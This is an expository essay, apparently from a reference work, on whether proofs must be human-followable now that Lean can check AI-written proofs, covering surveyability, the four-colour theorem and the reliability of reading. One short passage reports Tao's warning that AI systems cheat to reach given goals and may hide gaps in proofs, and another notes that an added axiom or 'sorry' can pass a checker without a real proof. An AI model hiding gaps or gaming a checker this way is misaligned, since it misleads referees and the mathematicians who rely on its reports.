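# Human-Followable Proof as a Standard for Machine-Generated Mathematics and Science

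## What a proof does: establishing a result and explaining it

Human-followable proof is a standard for accepting results in mathematics and, more loosely, in science. A result meets the standard when someone has set it out in steps that a trained person can check and connect in a feasible time. Mathematicians rarely had to state this rule, because they could only check a proof by reading it. Software can now check proofs that nobody has read, and AI systems can write them. So people have to decide whether the standard is still worth enforcing, and what they would give up by keeping it or dropping it.

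### Informal proofs, formal proofs and the software that checks them

A proof is an argument that a statement must be true if certain other statements are. The proofs in mathematics journals are informal. They mix ordinary prose with symbols, and their purpose is to convince and inform other mathematicians. They leave out many steps, as when an author writes "by standard arguments" and trusts the reader to supply those arguments.

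A formal proof is a finite list of lines in a fixed symbolic language, where every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference. An axiom is a starting statement that needs no proof, such as "every whole number has a next one". A rule of inference is a pattern for getting a new line from earlier ones. For example, one rule lets anyone who has the lines A and "if A then B" write down B. The rules depend only on the shapes of the symbols, so a computer can apply them, as could a clerk who doesn't know what A is about.

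A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs, used by people and now by AI systems. The most important one for recent events is Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify that computer programs work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mathematicians adopted it later. The kernel, a small piece of code at the centre of the software, checks each proof. A step counts only if the kernel accepts it, so a user who trusts the kernel need not trust the rest of the program, or the person or AI system that wrote the proof. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) therefore rates a proof that has passed a small kernel well above an informal argument from a language model, which may contain a subtle error.

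Mathlib is the shared library of definitions and theorems for Lean. Human reviewers vet its contents, and later proofs can build on them instead of starting from the axioms. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes one contribution to the library, the theory of the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. The contribution includes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture about where that function equals zero.

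Autoformalisation is machine translation of an informal statement or proof into a formal one. It is attractive because formalising by hand is slow. In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) estimate that it takes five to ten times longer than writing the informal proof. AI systems already do some of this work. Anthropic's model Claude found a new result as a by-product of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the argument to understand it, while Claude and another employee formalised it in Lean.

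A certificate is any object that a program can check to establish a result, whether or not anyone understands it. The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate that 8,051 is not a prime number, because their product is 8,051. A file of Lean code that passes the kernel's check is also a certificate, usually a much larger one.

### One result, two proofs

The first four running totals of the odd numbers, starting from 1, are 1, 4, 9 and 16. These are squares, and the general claim is that the first n odd numbers add up to n².

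The textbook proof uses induction, which means proving the first case and then proving that each case leads to the next. For n = 1, the sum is 1, which equals 1². Suppose that for some number k, the first k odd numbers add up to k². The next odd number is 2k + 1, and adding it gives k² + 2k + 1. This equals (k + 1)², which is the claim for k + 1. The claim therefore holds for every n, since each case follows from the one before it.

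The other proof uses a square of dots. Start with one dot and wrap L-shaped layers around two of its sides. In this picture each digit stands for a dot, and its value is the number of the layer that the dot belongs to:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The layers contain 1, 3, 5 and 7 dots, and together they form a 4-by-4 square of 16 dots. To enlarge any k-by-k square by one layer, you add k dots along one side, k along an adjacent side and one in the corner between them. That makes 2k + 1 dots, which is the next odd number.

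Both proofs establish the result. They are logically similar, since adding a layer of 2k + 1 dots is the equation k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)² in another form, and a strict reader would want the induction for the dots as well (a drawing of 16 dots settles only the first four cases). But the induction only confirms the answer n², which someone had to supply beforehand, while a reader can find it from the dots. The dots also show why odd numbers are involved, because each new layer has two equal sides and a corner, so its number of dots is always odd.

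The layers also help a reader extend the result and correct misstatements of it. Wrapping layers around three faces of a cube gives layers of 1, 7, 19 and 37 dots, which add up to 64, or 4³. A reader who has understood the square can find this without help. If someone misstates the original claim by giving the last odd number as 2n + 1 instead of 2n − 1, the reader can see that the claim is wrong and how to correct it, because a layer of 2n + 1 dots goes around an n-by-n square and makes the total (n + 1)².

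A reader fluent in algebra may fairly say that all of this was visible in the equation, so explanation depends on the reader in a way that correctness does not. This doesn't mean that pictures are only for beginners. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) recounts the philosopher Marcus Giaquinto's case for visual mathematics, which he calls pervasive, with examples from Euclid's geometry to knot theory.

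### Four things a reader can get from a proof

The odd-number example shows four separate things a proof can give its reader: assurance that the result is true, a reason why it is true, a method usable elsewhere, and a way to find errors. In *Rethinking Proof with Sketchpad*, De Villiers (1999) had already named six functions of proof (verification, explanation, systematisation, discovery, communication and intellectual challenge) and given verification no special rank.

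Formal proof is best at providing assurance. Many philosophers hold the Standard View, on which an informal proof is good because it describes or sketches a formal proof that could in principle be written out. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) grant most of the facts behind this view. They do not think anyone could exhibit an accepted proof that cannot be formalised in any possible system. But they deny that a proof gets its value from its connection to a formal proof. A formally correct proof may concern structures that no mathematician has any use for, and some failed proofs have been exceptionally valuable to the field. Defenders can reply that the Standard View was only ever about justification, and that one can accept it and still want other things from a proof. On that reading the two sides are close,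 but they still disagree about justification, since Weatherall and Wolfson hold that mathematicians are generally entitled to believe their theorems without having the formal proofs.

Mathematicians want reasons as well as assurance. They routinely look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, as *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) points out, and this would be a waste of effort if they wanted only assurance. The topologist William Thurston made the same point in 1994 about people new to computers, who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realize that they wanted understanding rather than a list. His own career shows that a reason can also come without assurance. His geometrization theorem was a grand insight with what *Mathematical Illustration* calls "beautiful but insufficient hints", and he never published the full proof. The mathematicians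 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn cited this as an example when they argued against speculative mathematics.

The case for valuing proofs for their methods comes mostly from a 1999 essay by Yehuda Rav. He imagined an oracle that could rule on the truth of any mathematical statement, and argued that it would end mathematics, because mathematicians invent their concepts and techniques while looking for proofs. According to Weatherall and Wolfson, his argument also assumed that automated provers cannot have new ideas. That premise is now hard to defend, since *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes a general-purpose AI system that resolved a prominent open problem with a construction that experts had missed. The rest of Rav's argument still holds, but the question is now whether people can get the new idea out of the proof. In this case they could. A group that included the mathematicians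 Noga Alon and Tim Gowers checked the proof, simplified it and put it in context.

The fourth function, finding errors, depends on the reader seeing how the parts of an argument fit together. In 2011 Edward Nelson claimed that the Peano axioms, the usual basis for arithmetic, contradict one another. Hardly anyone expected him to be right, but other mathematicians read the argument and found a subtle flaw, and Nelson withdrew the claim. Klowden and Tao, who describe this episode, add that a clear strategy also makes an argument robust. One misplaced sign can ruin a long calculation, but a reader who knows the calculation's purpose can often repair it.

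For most of history, reading a proof supplied all four, to degrees that varied with the proof and the reader. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, still treats certainty and an understanding of why a result is true as joint characteristics of proof. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) observes that the goals of mathematics used to advance together, so mathematicians could pursue one or two and count on the others to follow.

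Machine checking separates assurance from the other things a proof can provide. Acceptance by a kernel gives assurance alone, and only for the statement exactly as written in the code. The kernel is a great help to whoever is writing the proof, because it rejects faulty steps. But its acceptance of the finished file doesn't help a reader judge whether a neighbouring claim is sound or what would happen if one assumption changed. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted in Hindustan Times, wrote in November 2026 that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

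### The trade-off

In 2026 this question began to matter outside philosophy. Understanding AI reports that in May an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about unit distances between points, in September OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in October it released 706 results at once, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Companies choose which successes to announce, so the more careful evidence comes from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. Tao reports that in its second batch, expert referees passed at least one AI solution to seven of the ten problems, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each.

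Requiring steps that people can follow may exclude true results or weaken them. Some results may have no proof short enough for a person to follow, and others may have one that no expert finds the time to work through. An author who must produce a readable argument may also settle for a narrower theorem than the machine could have proved. But dropping the requirement may leave people assured that a result is true yet unable to explain it, extend it or look for errors in it.

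How much is lost by excluding proofs that no human can follow depends on what people want the result for. Mathematicians often prove theorems on the assumption that some conjecture holds, and all of those theorems become unconditional once anyone certifies the conjecture, even if no one understands the proof. Weatherall and Wolfson think proofs that no human can understand contribute nothing to the activity that mathematicians are engaged in. They also allow that one can argue for the value of merely knowing that a theorem is true, because it can help prove others. It is difficult to hold both positions without qualifying at least one.

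Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, thinks understanding is becoming more important. If the cost of a correct proof is falling towards zero, then the scarce resource is a community's shared understanding of why a result matters and how to extend it, and rejecting a few correct proofs is no great loss. The conclusion depends on that premise, and not all proofs are cheap yet. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that only organisations able to spend on OpenAI's scale could reproduce a result of that kind, although anyone can run the Lean code that checks it.

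However, a loss of understanding could lead to further losses. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) predicts that administrators and funding bodies, seeing machines both generate and verify proofs, will be tempted to conclude that nobody needs to pay for human understanding any more. Fewer people would then be able to work out from a certificate why a result is true. The essay has no data for this forecast about budgets, but the incentive it describes is real enough.

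The requirement can also be more or less strict. One could ask that a person be able to follow every step. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* makes the milder suggestion that journals and societies might require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce. Tao would withhold publication unless the authors can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on the result. Both standards would exclude fewer proofs than the first, but they also guarantee the reader less, since a good talk can convey why a theorem holds to an audience that could not check any of its lemmas.

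## Surveyability: whether a person can check a proof by reading it

Philosophers use the term "surveyability" for two abilities: checking a proof's steps and grasping the proof as a whole. A referee can check every lemma without being able to say why the theorem holds, and the audience at a good talk can have the opposite problem. Most of the philosophers' arguments go back to a computer-assisted proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976.

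### What "surveyable" means

"Surveyable" translates *übersichtlich*, which Ludwig Wittgenstein used of proofs in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. As *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* points out, he linked it closely to copying. People must be able to reproduce a proof and to recognise whether they have reproduced the same one. Arithmetic written in strokes fails this test even with fairly small numbers. A reader can check 83 × 97 = 8,051 in a minute in ordinary numerals. In strokes it becomes 83 rows of 97 strokes beside a row of 8,051, and nobody could see at a glance whether a copyist had dropped one, or therefore whether the copy proved the same thing as the original.

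*Wittgenstein, Turing, and "Surveyability"* argues that Wittgenstein's 1937 remark that a proof must be surveyable was meant to draw attention to what mathematicians do. On this account, he was not banning long proofs, and his remark did not refute the idea that every proof has a corresponding formal proof. Later philosophers nevertheless turned surveyability into a requirement.

Thomas Tymoczko published an influential paper on the four-colour theorem in 1979. He held that proofs are convincing, surveyable and formalisable, where "surveyable" means that mathematicians can go through a proof and check it. Surveyability and formalisability often conflict, because writing a proof out formally tends to make it far too long to read.

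In 2006 O. Bradley Bassler distinguished two kinds of surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if a reader can check each step in turn, and globally surveyable if a reader can grasp it as a whole. Kenny Easwaran's notion of transferability, which Weatherall and Wolfson quote, is close to local surveyability. It requires that a relevant expert become convinced just by considering the steps, without having to trust the author. A team can survey a paper locally even if no member can survey it globally. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes papers with 20 authors who each understand their own part while nobody understands the whole, which doesn't bother him.

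Both kinds depend on the time available. Levent Alpöge published only code for his claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis because, he said, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). An expert who checked ten pages every working day would need about a hundred years, so no one person could survey the proof even if each page were readable.

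### How the four-colour proof works

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England and noticed that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. (Counties that touch only at a point don't count as neighbours.) The question of whether four colours are enough for every map remained open for 124 years, by Appel and Haken's count.

Their proof starts by supposing that some map needs five colours, and considers such a map with as few countries as possible. Every map with fewer countries then needs at most four colours. The aim is to show that this smallest map would have to contain an arrangement of countries that it cannot contain.

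A configuration is an arrangement of neighbouring countries. It is reducible if it cannot occur in the smallest map that needs more than four colours, because a four-colouring of some smaller map would always lead to a four-colouring of the whole map. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. So an unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the four-colour theorem.

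A country with three sides is the easiest reducible configuration. If we shrink the country to a point, we can colour the smaller map with four colours. The three neighbours use at most three of them, so when we restore the country, we can give it the fourth.

A four-sided country takes more work, since its neighbours may use all four colours. Suppose they are red, blue, green and yellow, in order around it. Consider the chain of all countries you can reach from the red neighbour by stepping only through red and green ones. If this chain doesn't include the green neighbour, you can swap red and green throughout it. The red neighbour is now green, and red is free for the country in the middle. If the chain does include the green neighbour, it forms a barrier between the blue neighbour and the yellow one. A blue-and-yellow chain from the blue neighbour can't reach the yellow neighbour, so swapping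 blue and yellow in that chain frees blue.

The barrister Alfred Kempe introduced this method in 1879, together with an unavoidable set. One can assume that exactly three countries meet at every corner, and count the surrounding sea as a country. Each country gets a score of 6 minus its number of sides. If the map has V corners, E borders and F countries, the scores add up to 6F − 2E, because each border is a side of two countries. Euler's formula gives V − E + F = 2, and 3V = 2E because three borders meet at each corner and each border has two ends. These equations make the total score 12. A cube, for example, has six four-sided faces that score 2 each. Countries with six or more sides score zero or less, so every map contains a country with two, three, four or five sides.

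Kempe correctly showed that countries with two, three and four sides are reducible, and he thought he had shown the same for five. The five-sided case requires two swaps, and the first can break the barrier the second depends on. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), mathematicians had found the proof convincing and accepted it for over a decade.

Appel and Haken replaced the lone five-sided country with a long list of larger configurations. To find the list, they moved scores between neighbouring countries according to fixed rules. This leaves the total at 12, so some country must end up with a positive score. They worked out which surroundings allow a positive score, and these gave them an unavoidable set. They did most of this part by hand.

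A computer then checked that every configuration was reducible. For each one, the program went through every colouring of the ring of countries around it and tested whether that colouring extended to the inside, either directly or after swaps like Kempe's. The largest rings had 14 countries, and such a ring has 199,291 colourings, counting those that differ only in the names of the colours as one. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) gives the number of configurations as 1,834, and *Explanation* (2023) gives it as 1,482. The figures differ because Appel and Haken later shortened their list. The computing took more than a thousand hours.

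In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a new proof of the four color theorem on the same plan. It used 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving the scores, compared with several hundred rules in Appel and Haken's proof. Robertson and his colleagues had first tried to read the original proof but gave up, partly because of the computer's part. The part meant for human readers was also an obstacle, so complicated and tedious that, as far as they knew, nobody had checked it completely and independently. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt had found a significant error in that part, which Appel and Haken repaired. Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, mentions that some people believe the newer proof may be the first complete one.

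So the original proof was hard to survey locally, even in the parts that didn't involve a computer. Globally, it is only partly surveyable. A lay reader can follow the plan in a few paragraphs, which isn't true of most research mathematics. But as *Explanation* observes, the case study proves that all 1,482 configurations are reducible and doesn't seem to explain why. Thomas, who helped to prove the theorem, describes it in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* as not yet fully understood.

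### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

Tymoczko accepted the four-colour theorem. His argument was about what mathematicians commit themselves to when they accept it:

1. Mathematicians can survey a proof, and this is part of what makes it a proof.
2. No mathematician has surveyed the computer's part of the Appel–Haken argument, and none could.
3. Anyone who accepts the theorem therefore relies on a further claim, that such computers running such programs give reliable results.
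4. The evidence for that claim comes from experience with machines, like the evidence that a telescope is reliable.
5. Knowledge of the theorem is therefore empirical, which means that it depends on observation and cannot rest on reasoning alone.

Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, who proves many theorems in the ordinary way. Simon then begins to give only his word for the harder ones, and other Martians get used to writing "Simon says" in their proofs. Tymoczko thought that mathematicians use "by computer" in the same way. People have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but Tymoczko thought that a traditional proof needs no such evidence.

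Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, but that surveyability is not part of what makes it one. Surveyability is also a matter of degree and varies with the reader, and an argument doesn't stop being a proof because a student gets lost in it. Teller's distinction seems right, but if nobody can check a proof, mathematicians still need some reason to believe that it is one.

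Teller also disputed the claim that nobody could check the computer's part step by step. A clerk who spent a minute on each colouring of a 14-country ring would need about 3,300 hours, or 20 months of eight-hour working days, to check one configuration of that size. With one clerk for each configuration, 1,482 clerks could finish in under two years. In principle, then, people could survey the whole proof locally, but each clerk would have seen only one configuration, and whoever combined the reports would have to trust the other clerks.

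Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, agreed with Tymoczko that relying on the computer involves empirical assumptions, but argued that calculating with paper and pencil involves them just as much. Someone who uses a long multiplication in a proof assumes that the method is sound, that the instructions implement it correctly, that whoever did the multiplication followed them, and that the figure on the page is the one they obtained. On this view, mathematics has been partly empirical for as long as people have calculated, and the four-colour theorem only made this obvious.

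Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that relying on a computer does not by itself make a person's knowledge merely empirical. He compared a computer's output to another person's word. In his view, people are entitled to accept an intelligible statement from a rational source unless they have a reason to doubt it, without first collecting evidence that the source is reliable. They need their eyes to read a printout, but they also need them to read a journal, and nobody concludes that the journal's theorems are empirical. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) cites Burge for the related point that the machine only mechanises ordinary human mathematical abilities. This fits the four-colour case well, since the program used Kempe's swaps on configurations that people had chosen.

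Burge's reply has limits. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* notes that the entitlement strictly covers only the computer's result about the listed configurations, and that people still need human mathematics to get from that result to the theorem. The entitlement also lapses when there is a reason to doubt the program, and anyone who has written software has such a reason. Even if Burge is right that the knowledge need not be empirical, a careful person would want to test the program.

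Other replies concern Tymoczko's comparison with experiments. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, thinks that mathematicians have to accept machines as amplifiers of human reasoning, and that doing so doesn't make mathematics empirical. Extensive calculations have long suggested that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but nobody counts them as a proof. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments entered the dispute, and argue that the distinction dissolves some of the alleged problems. An experiment can surprise the physicist who repeats it, because nature may not behave as the theory predicts. But if a second run of the four-colour program gave a different answer, everyone would conclude that one of the machines had malfunctioned.

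A malfunction could still undermine the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem. The philosopher Alcolea concluded that the proof lacks rigour and may have missed a map that needs five colours. *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof* answers that the unusual use of a computer doesn't by itself make the result less convincing than other proofs. According to *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics*, the proof could fail either because the human reasoning contains an error or because all the computers that have run the check had a hardware or firmware fault. Each run on a different machine makes the second possibility less likely.

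Detlefsen and Luker's reply is the most damaging of these, because it shows that confidence in a surveyed proof depends partly on the track record of the people who read it. Tymoczko needed a sharp contrast between surveyed proofs, which he took to rest on reason, and the four-colour proof, which rests partly on the track record of a computer.

### How reliable reading is

Suppose that a proof has 10,000 steps, and that each step independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error that its readers miss. The chance that all the steps are sound is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that the proof contains at least one missed error. For a proof of 100 steps, that chance would be about 1%. Reading works well for short arguments, which are the source of most people's confidence in it.

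Kempe's flawed proof was short, and mathematicians still accepted it for 11 years. Weatherall and Wolfson borrow Silvia De Toffoli's term "simil-proof" for an apparent proof that has no obvious errors but may later turn out to be fallacious. A reader who has just checked an argument can't distinguish a convincing simil-proof from a proof.

The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups is at the other extreme of length. A finite group is a finite collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations and reflections that leave a square looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, somewhat as every whole number breaks down into primes, and the theorem lists all the simple ones. Its proof fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred authors, and probably no one has read it all. Daniel Gorenstein announced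 its completion in the early 1980s, but one part depended on a long manuscript that its author had never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with two volumes of more than 1,200 pages. By then mathematicians had used the theorem for about two decades, some of them knowing about the gap.

Aschbacher judges that a proof of this size almost certainly contains errors, and that each of them is very likely to be easy to repair. This position is reasonable, but it is a judgement about probabilities, based on how earlier errors turned out, and it falls short of the certainty that Tymoczko attributed to traditional proofs.

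Referees tried hard to check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture but could not finish. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Hales announced a proof, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson, that combined hundreds of pages of text with a large body of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed 12 referees. After about four years of work, they reported that they were "99% certain" of the proof but had run out of energy and could not certify all the calculations. The journal published the paper in 2005, and Hales had by then started work on a formal proof.

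Nobody calculated the 99%, so it is unclear what it measured. It also sounds safer than it is, because a theorem that relied on 100 independent results, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, would have a 63% chance of relying on at least one false result.

Few papers get anything like this attention. In a 2014 essay, Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described errors in his own papers. In about 2000, while lecturing on a paper he had written in the early 1990s, he discovered that a key lemma was false as stated. Other mathematicians had been studying and using the paper for years. He repaired the argument with a weaker lemma. In 1998, Carlos Simpson had released a counterexample to the main theorem of another paper, which Voevodsky had written with Mikhail Kapranov. Simpson couldn't say where their proof went wrong, and Voevodsky didn't accept that it was wrong until 2013.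 He concluded that hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments known to be correct. One mathematician's errors don't show how common such errors are, but Voevodsky was a far more careful author than most.

The latest case is a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original hypothesis to a wider family of functions. *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) released it on 20 November, hours after Alpöge's code appeared. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on the proof for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, his former doctoral adviser, had been reading it for months and had given extensive feedback. According to a newspaper report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Conrad described the proof as credible and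 without major gaps.

About eight hours after releasing the draft, Vakil added a note saying that several people had written to him about problems in the proof they had found with the help of different AI models, Torres reports. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Vakil gave no details and took no position on whether the strategy was correct. The problems were still unresolved some days later, when TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* appeared.

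The evidence doesn't show that human reading failed here, or that an afternoon's checking overturned months of an expert's work. Masullo said that the draft was unfit for submission, and Rzeczpospolita found that on page 522 he had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the position of the zeros. Conrad and Masullo had planned another year of work and more readers before any announcement. The proof had not been refereed, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the reported problems are real or fatal. The case does suggest that people with AI models can now look for faults in a 940-page manuscript within hours, which no human panel could do.

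### Why mathematics holds up better than the arithmetic suggests

Important theorems are not regularly overturned, even though the 63% figure suggests that long proofs are fragile enough that they should be. Jeremy Avigad addressed this puzzle in a 2021 paper on the reliability of mathematical inference. He defends the Standard View, so he has to explain how people can reliably tell from an informal proof that a formal one exists, when formal proofs are long and a single error invalidates them.

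His answer is that mathematicians divide a proof into lemmas they can test separately, rather than reading it as a chain of 10,000 links. They try the lemmas on examples, compare them with similar results, and look for another route to the same conclusion. A false lemma will often contradict something the reader already knows. Weatherall and Wolfson report that Avigad thinks the higher-level virtues of informal proofs may help people recognise when a formal counterpart exists. The features that make a proof globally surveyable would then also make local checking more reliable, because a reader who knows what a lemma is for can notice when it is stated too strongly.

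Repeated checking also makes errors less likely to survive. Suppose three readers go through the 10,000-step proof again, and each independently catches 90% of the remaining errors. The chance of an error in a given step falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, and the chance of at least one in the whole proof falls from 63% to about 0.1%. But readers are not independent. If the author is famous and a lemma looks routine, all three may skip it, as Voevodsky's readers did.

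The 63% is also the chance of an error, not the chance that the theorem is false or the proof worthless. After Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee found a serious flaw, which Wiles repaired within about a year. Kempe's theorem was true and his method survived. Avigad told Weatherall and Wolfson that formalizing an informal proof may involve filling gaps and correcting errors, so he doesn't expect a good informal proof to be flawless. This makes his position more plausible but weakens the standard, because if a proof counts as correct when competent people could repair it, its correctness depends partly on who is available to repair it.

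In 1979, the year of Tymoczko's paper, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a proof alone doesn't make mathematicians confident in a theorem. Colleagues hear about the proof, retell it, simplify it, look for flaws, and use the theorem in their own work. If the theorem survives this for long enough, they come to believe it. The three were arguing against the plan to prove computer programs correct by formal means. They thought such proofs would be so long and dull that nobody would want to discuss them over coffee, and so the process that corrects mathematicians' errors would never start.

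Thirty years later Lipton gave an example of this process. He wrote that he tended to believe Appel and Haken's proof was correct, but not from first-hand knowledge. He knew Appel's son well, and the son had told him about helping with the programming. Lipton also admired Haken's modesty in claiming credit for only the last 20 percent of the work.

A critic could say that this social process let Kempe's flawed proof stand for 11 years. The social account accurately describes how mathematicians come to believe theorems, and it explains why much-used theorems are safer than obscure ones, but it gives little reason to trust the obscure ones. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis cited Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published about 200,000 theorems a year, and remarked that most were ignored. Only a referee or two will have checked an ignored theorem. Their argument against program proofs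 also assumed that a person would have to do the checking, but a proof assistant can do it however tedious the proof is.

### Informal proofs written by AI systems

Readers have always had to ration their attention, so they use the author's name and the quality of the writing to decide how closely to check a proof. Tao told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, emphasising the wrong things, and that AI has made this signal unreliable. AI-written proofs look convincing whether they are right or wrong. He also warned that AI systems will cheat to reach a goal they are given, which matters because a proof is much harder to referee when its author wants to hide a gap than when the author has merely overlooked it.

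Tao was giving an expert's impression, and measured rates are scarce. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck et al., 2025) contains human grades for more than 5,000 proofs by language models, mostly of competition problems. When two graders judged the same proof, they agreed about 90% of the time. When they disagreed, one of them must have been wrong, so on average graders misjudged at least 5% of proofs. Some of those mistakes will have been rejections of correct proofs. But competition proofs run to a page or two, and graders often have a model solution beside them, so research proofs should be harder to judge.

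The First Proof project provides a small piece of evidence about research problems. In February 2026 OpenAI announced, after consulting experts, that six of its model's ten attempts at the first batch were probably correct. Outside mathematicians then read the attempts and found an error in one of the six, and OpenAI withdrew its claim about that proof. Six proofs are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the company chose both the experts and when to announce. The correction came quickly because many specialists were watching and the problems' authors already knew the answers, neither of which will be true for an AI-written proof of an ordinary lemma in a field with five active researchers.

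## Machine-checked proof: how a result is certified without being read

A lemma in a field with five active researchers may never get a careful reader. A proof assistant can still check it as strictly as a famous theorem. The software first has to turn the author's argument into a formal proof that leaves nothing to a reader's judgement.

### From a typed proof to a checked one

A complete Lean theorem can be as short as two lines. This one, adapted from an example in the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*, states that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true:

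```
theorem swap_and (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun pair => ⟨pair.right, pair.left⟩
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". Everything after := is the proof.

Lean treats every statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. Programmers use types to describe kinds of data. For example, 7 has the type "whole number". An object of the type A ∧ B is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of an implication is a function that converts any proof of the first statement into a proof of the second. The second line of the theorem is such a function. It takes a pair, with parts pair.left and pair.right, and returns a pair with those parts in the opposite order.

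Lean and its user get from the text to a checked theorem in four stages:

1. The author writes the proof, with as many shortcuts as Lean allows. Many of these are tactics, which are commands that build a proof piece by piece. A tactic called grind can find the whole proof of this theorem by itself.
2. The elaborator, a large part of Lean that users can extend, runs the tactics and fills in whatever the author left out. It produces a proof term, which is an expression in Lean's minimal internal language.
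3. The kernel works out the type of that term. Since pair.right proves B and pair.left proves A, the new pair has the type B ∧ A, so the function has the type A ∧ B → B ∧ A.
4. The kernel compares this type with the statement. They match, so Lean accepts the theorem, and later proofs can use it.

If the author had left the two parts in their original order, the function would have had the type A ∧ B → A ∧ B. That statement is true, but it isn't the theorem, so Lean would reject the proof.

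The kernel receives only the finished term, so a faulty tactic can waste the author's time but shouldn't get a false theorem accepted. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts balance without knowing the business.

The kernel also calculates. To check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, it can carry out the multiplication and compare the two sides. Some proofs need very long calculations of this kind.

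### What people still have to trust

A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces proofs that a small, independent program can check. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who began work on the proof-checking system Automath in 1967. If a system meets it, a sceptic can read the checker instead of the proof, or write another checker, so the checker has to be followable but the proof does not. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* puts the core of one independent Lean checker at just over 1,000 lines of code, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports. A specialist could read that in a few weeks.

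Anyone who relies on the result also has to accept the axioms behind it. Lean has three standard ones. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The quotient axiom lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same object, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. The axiom of choice lets them pick an object from any collection that isn't empty. Few mathematicians object to these, but an author can add more, including the theorem they claim to prove. To make such additions visible, Lean can print the axioms that a theorem depends on. The list also shows whether the author has skipped a step by writing "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder. In a discussion among Lean users about AI-written proofs of open problems, Rute (2025) would not rule out an extra axiom for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but he warned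 that each one makes the proof "twice as hard to trust".

The kernel could contain a bug, or its logic could be inconsistent, which would make any statement provable. The compiler could mistranslate the kernel's source code into machine instructions. The hardware could malfunction. Any of these faults could make a computer report a false proof as correct. Repeating the check on other machines deals with most hardware faults, and kernels written by different people in different languages reduce the other risks. None of these measures would detect a difference between the statement in the code and the one that people care about.

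### What earlier formal proofs settled

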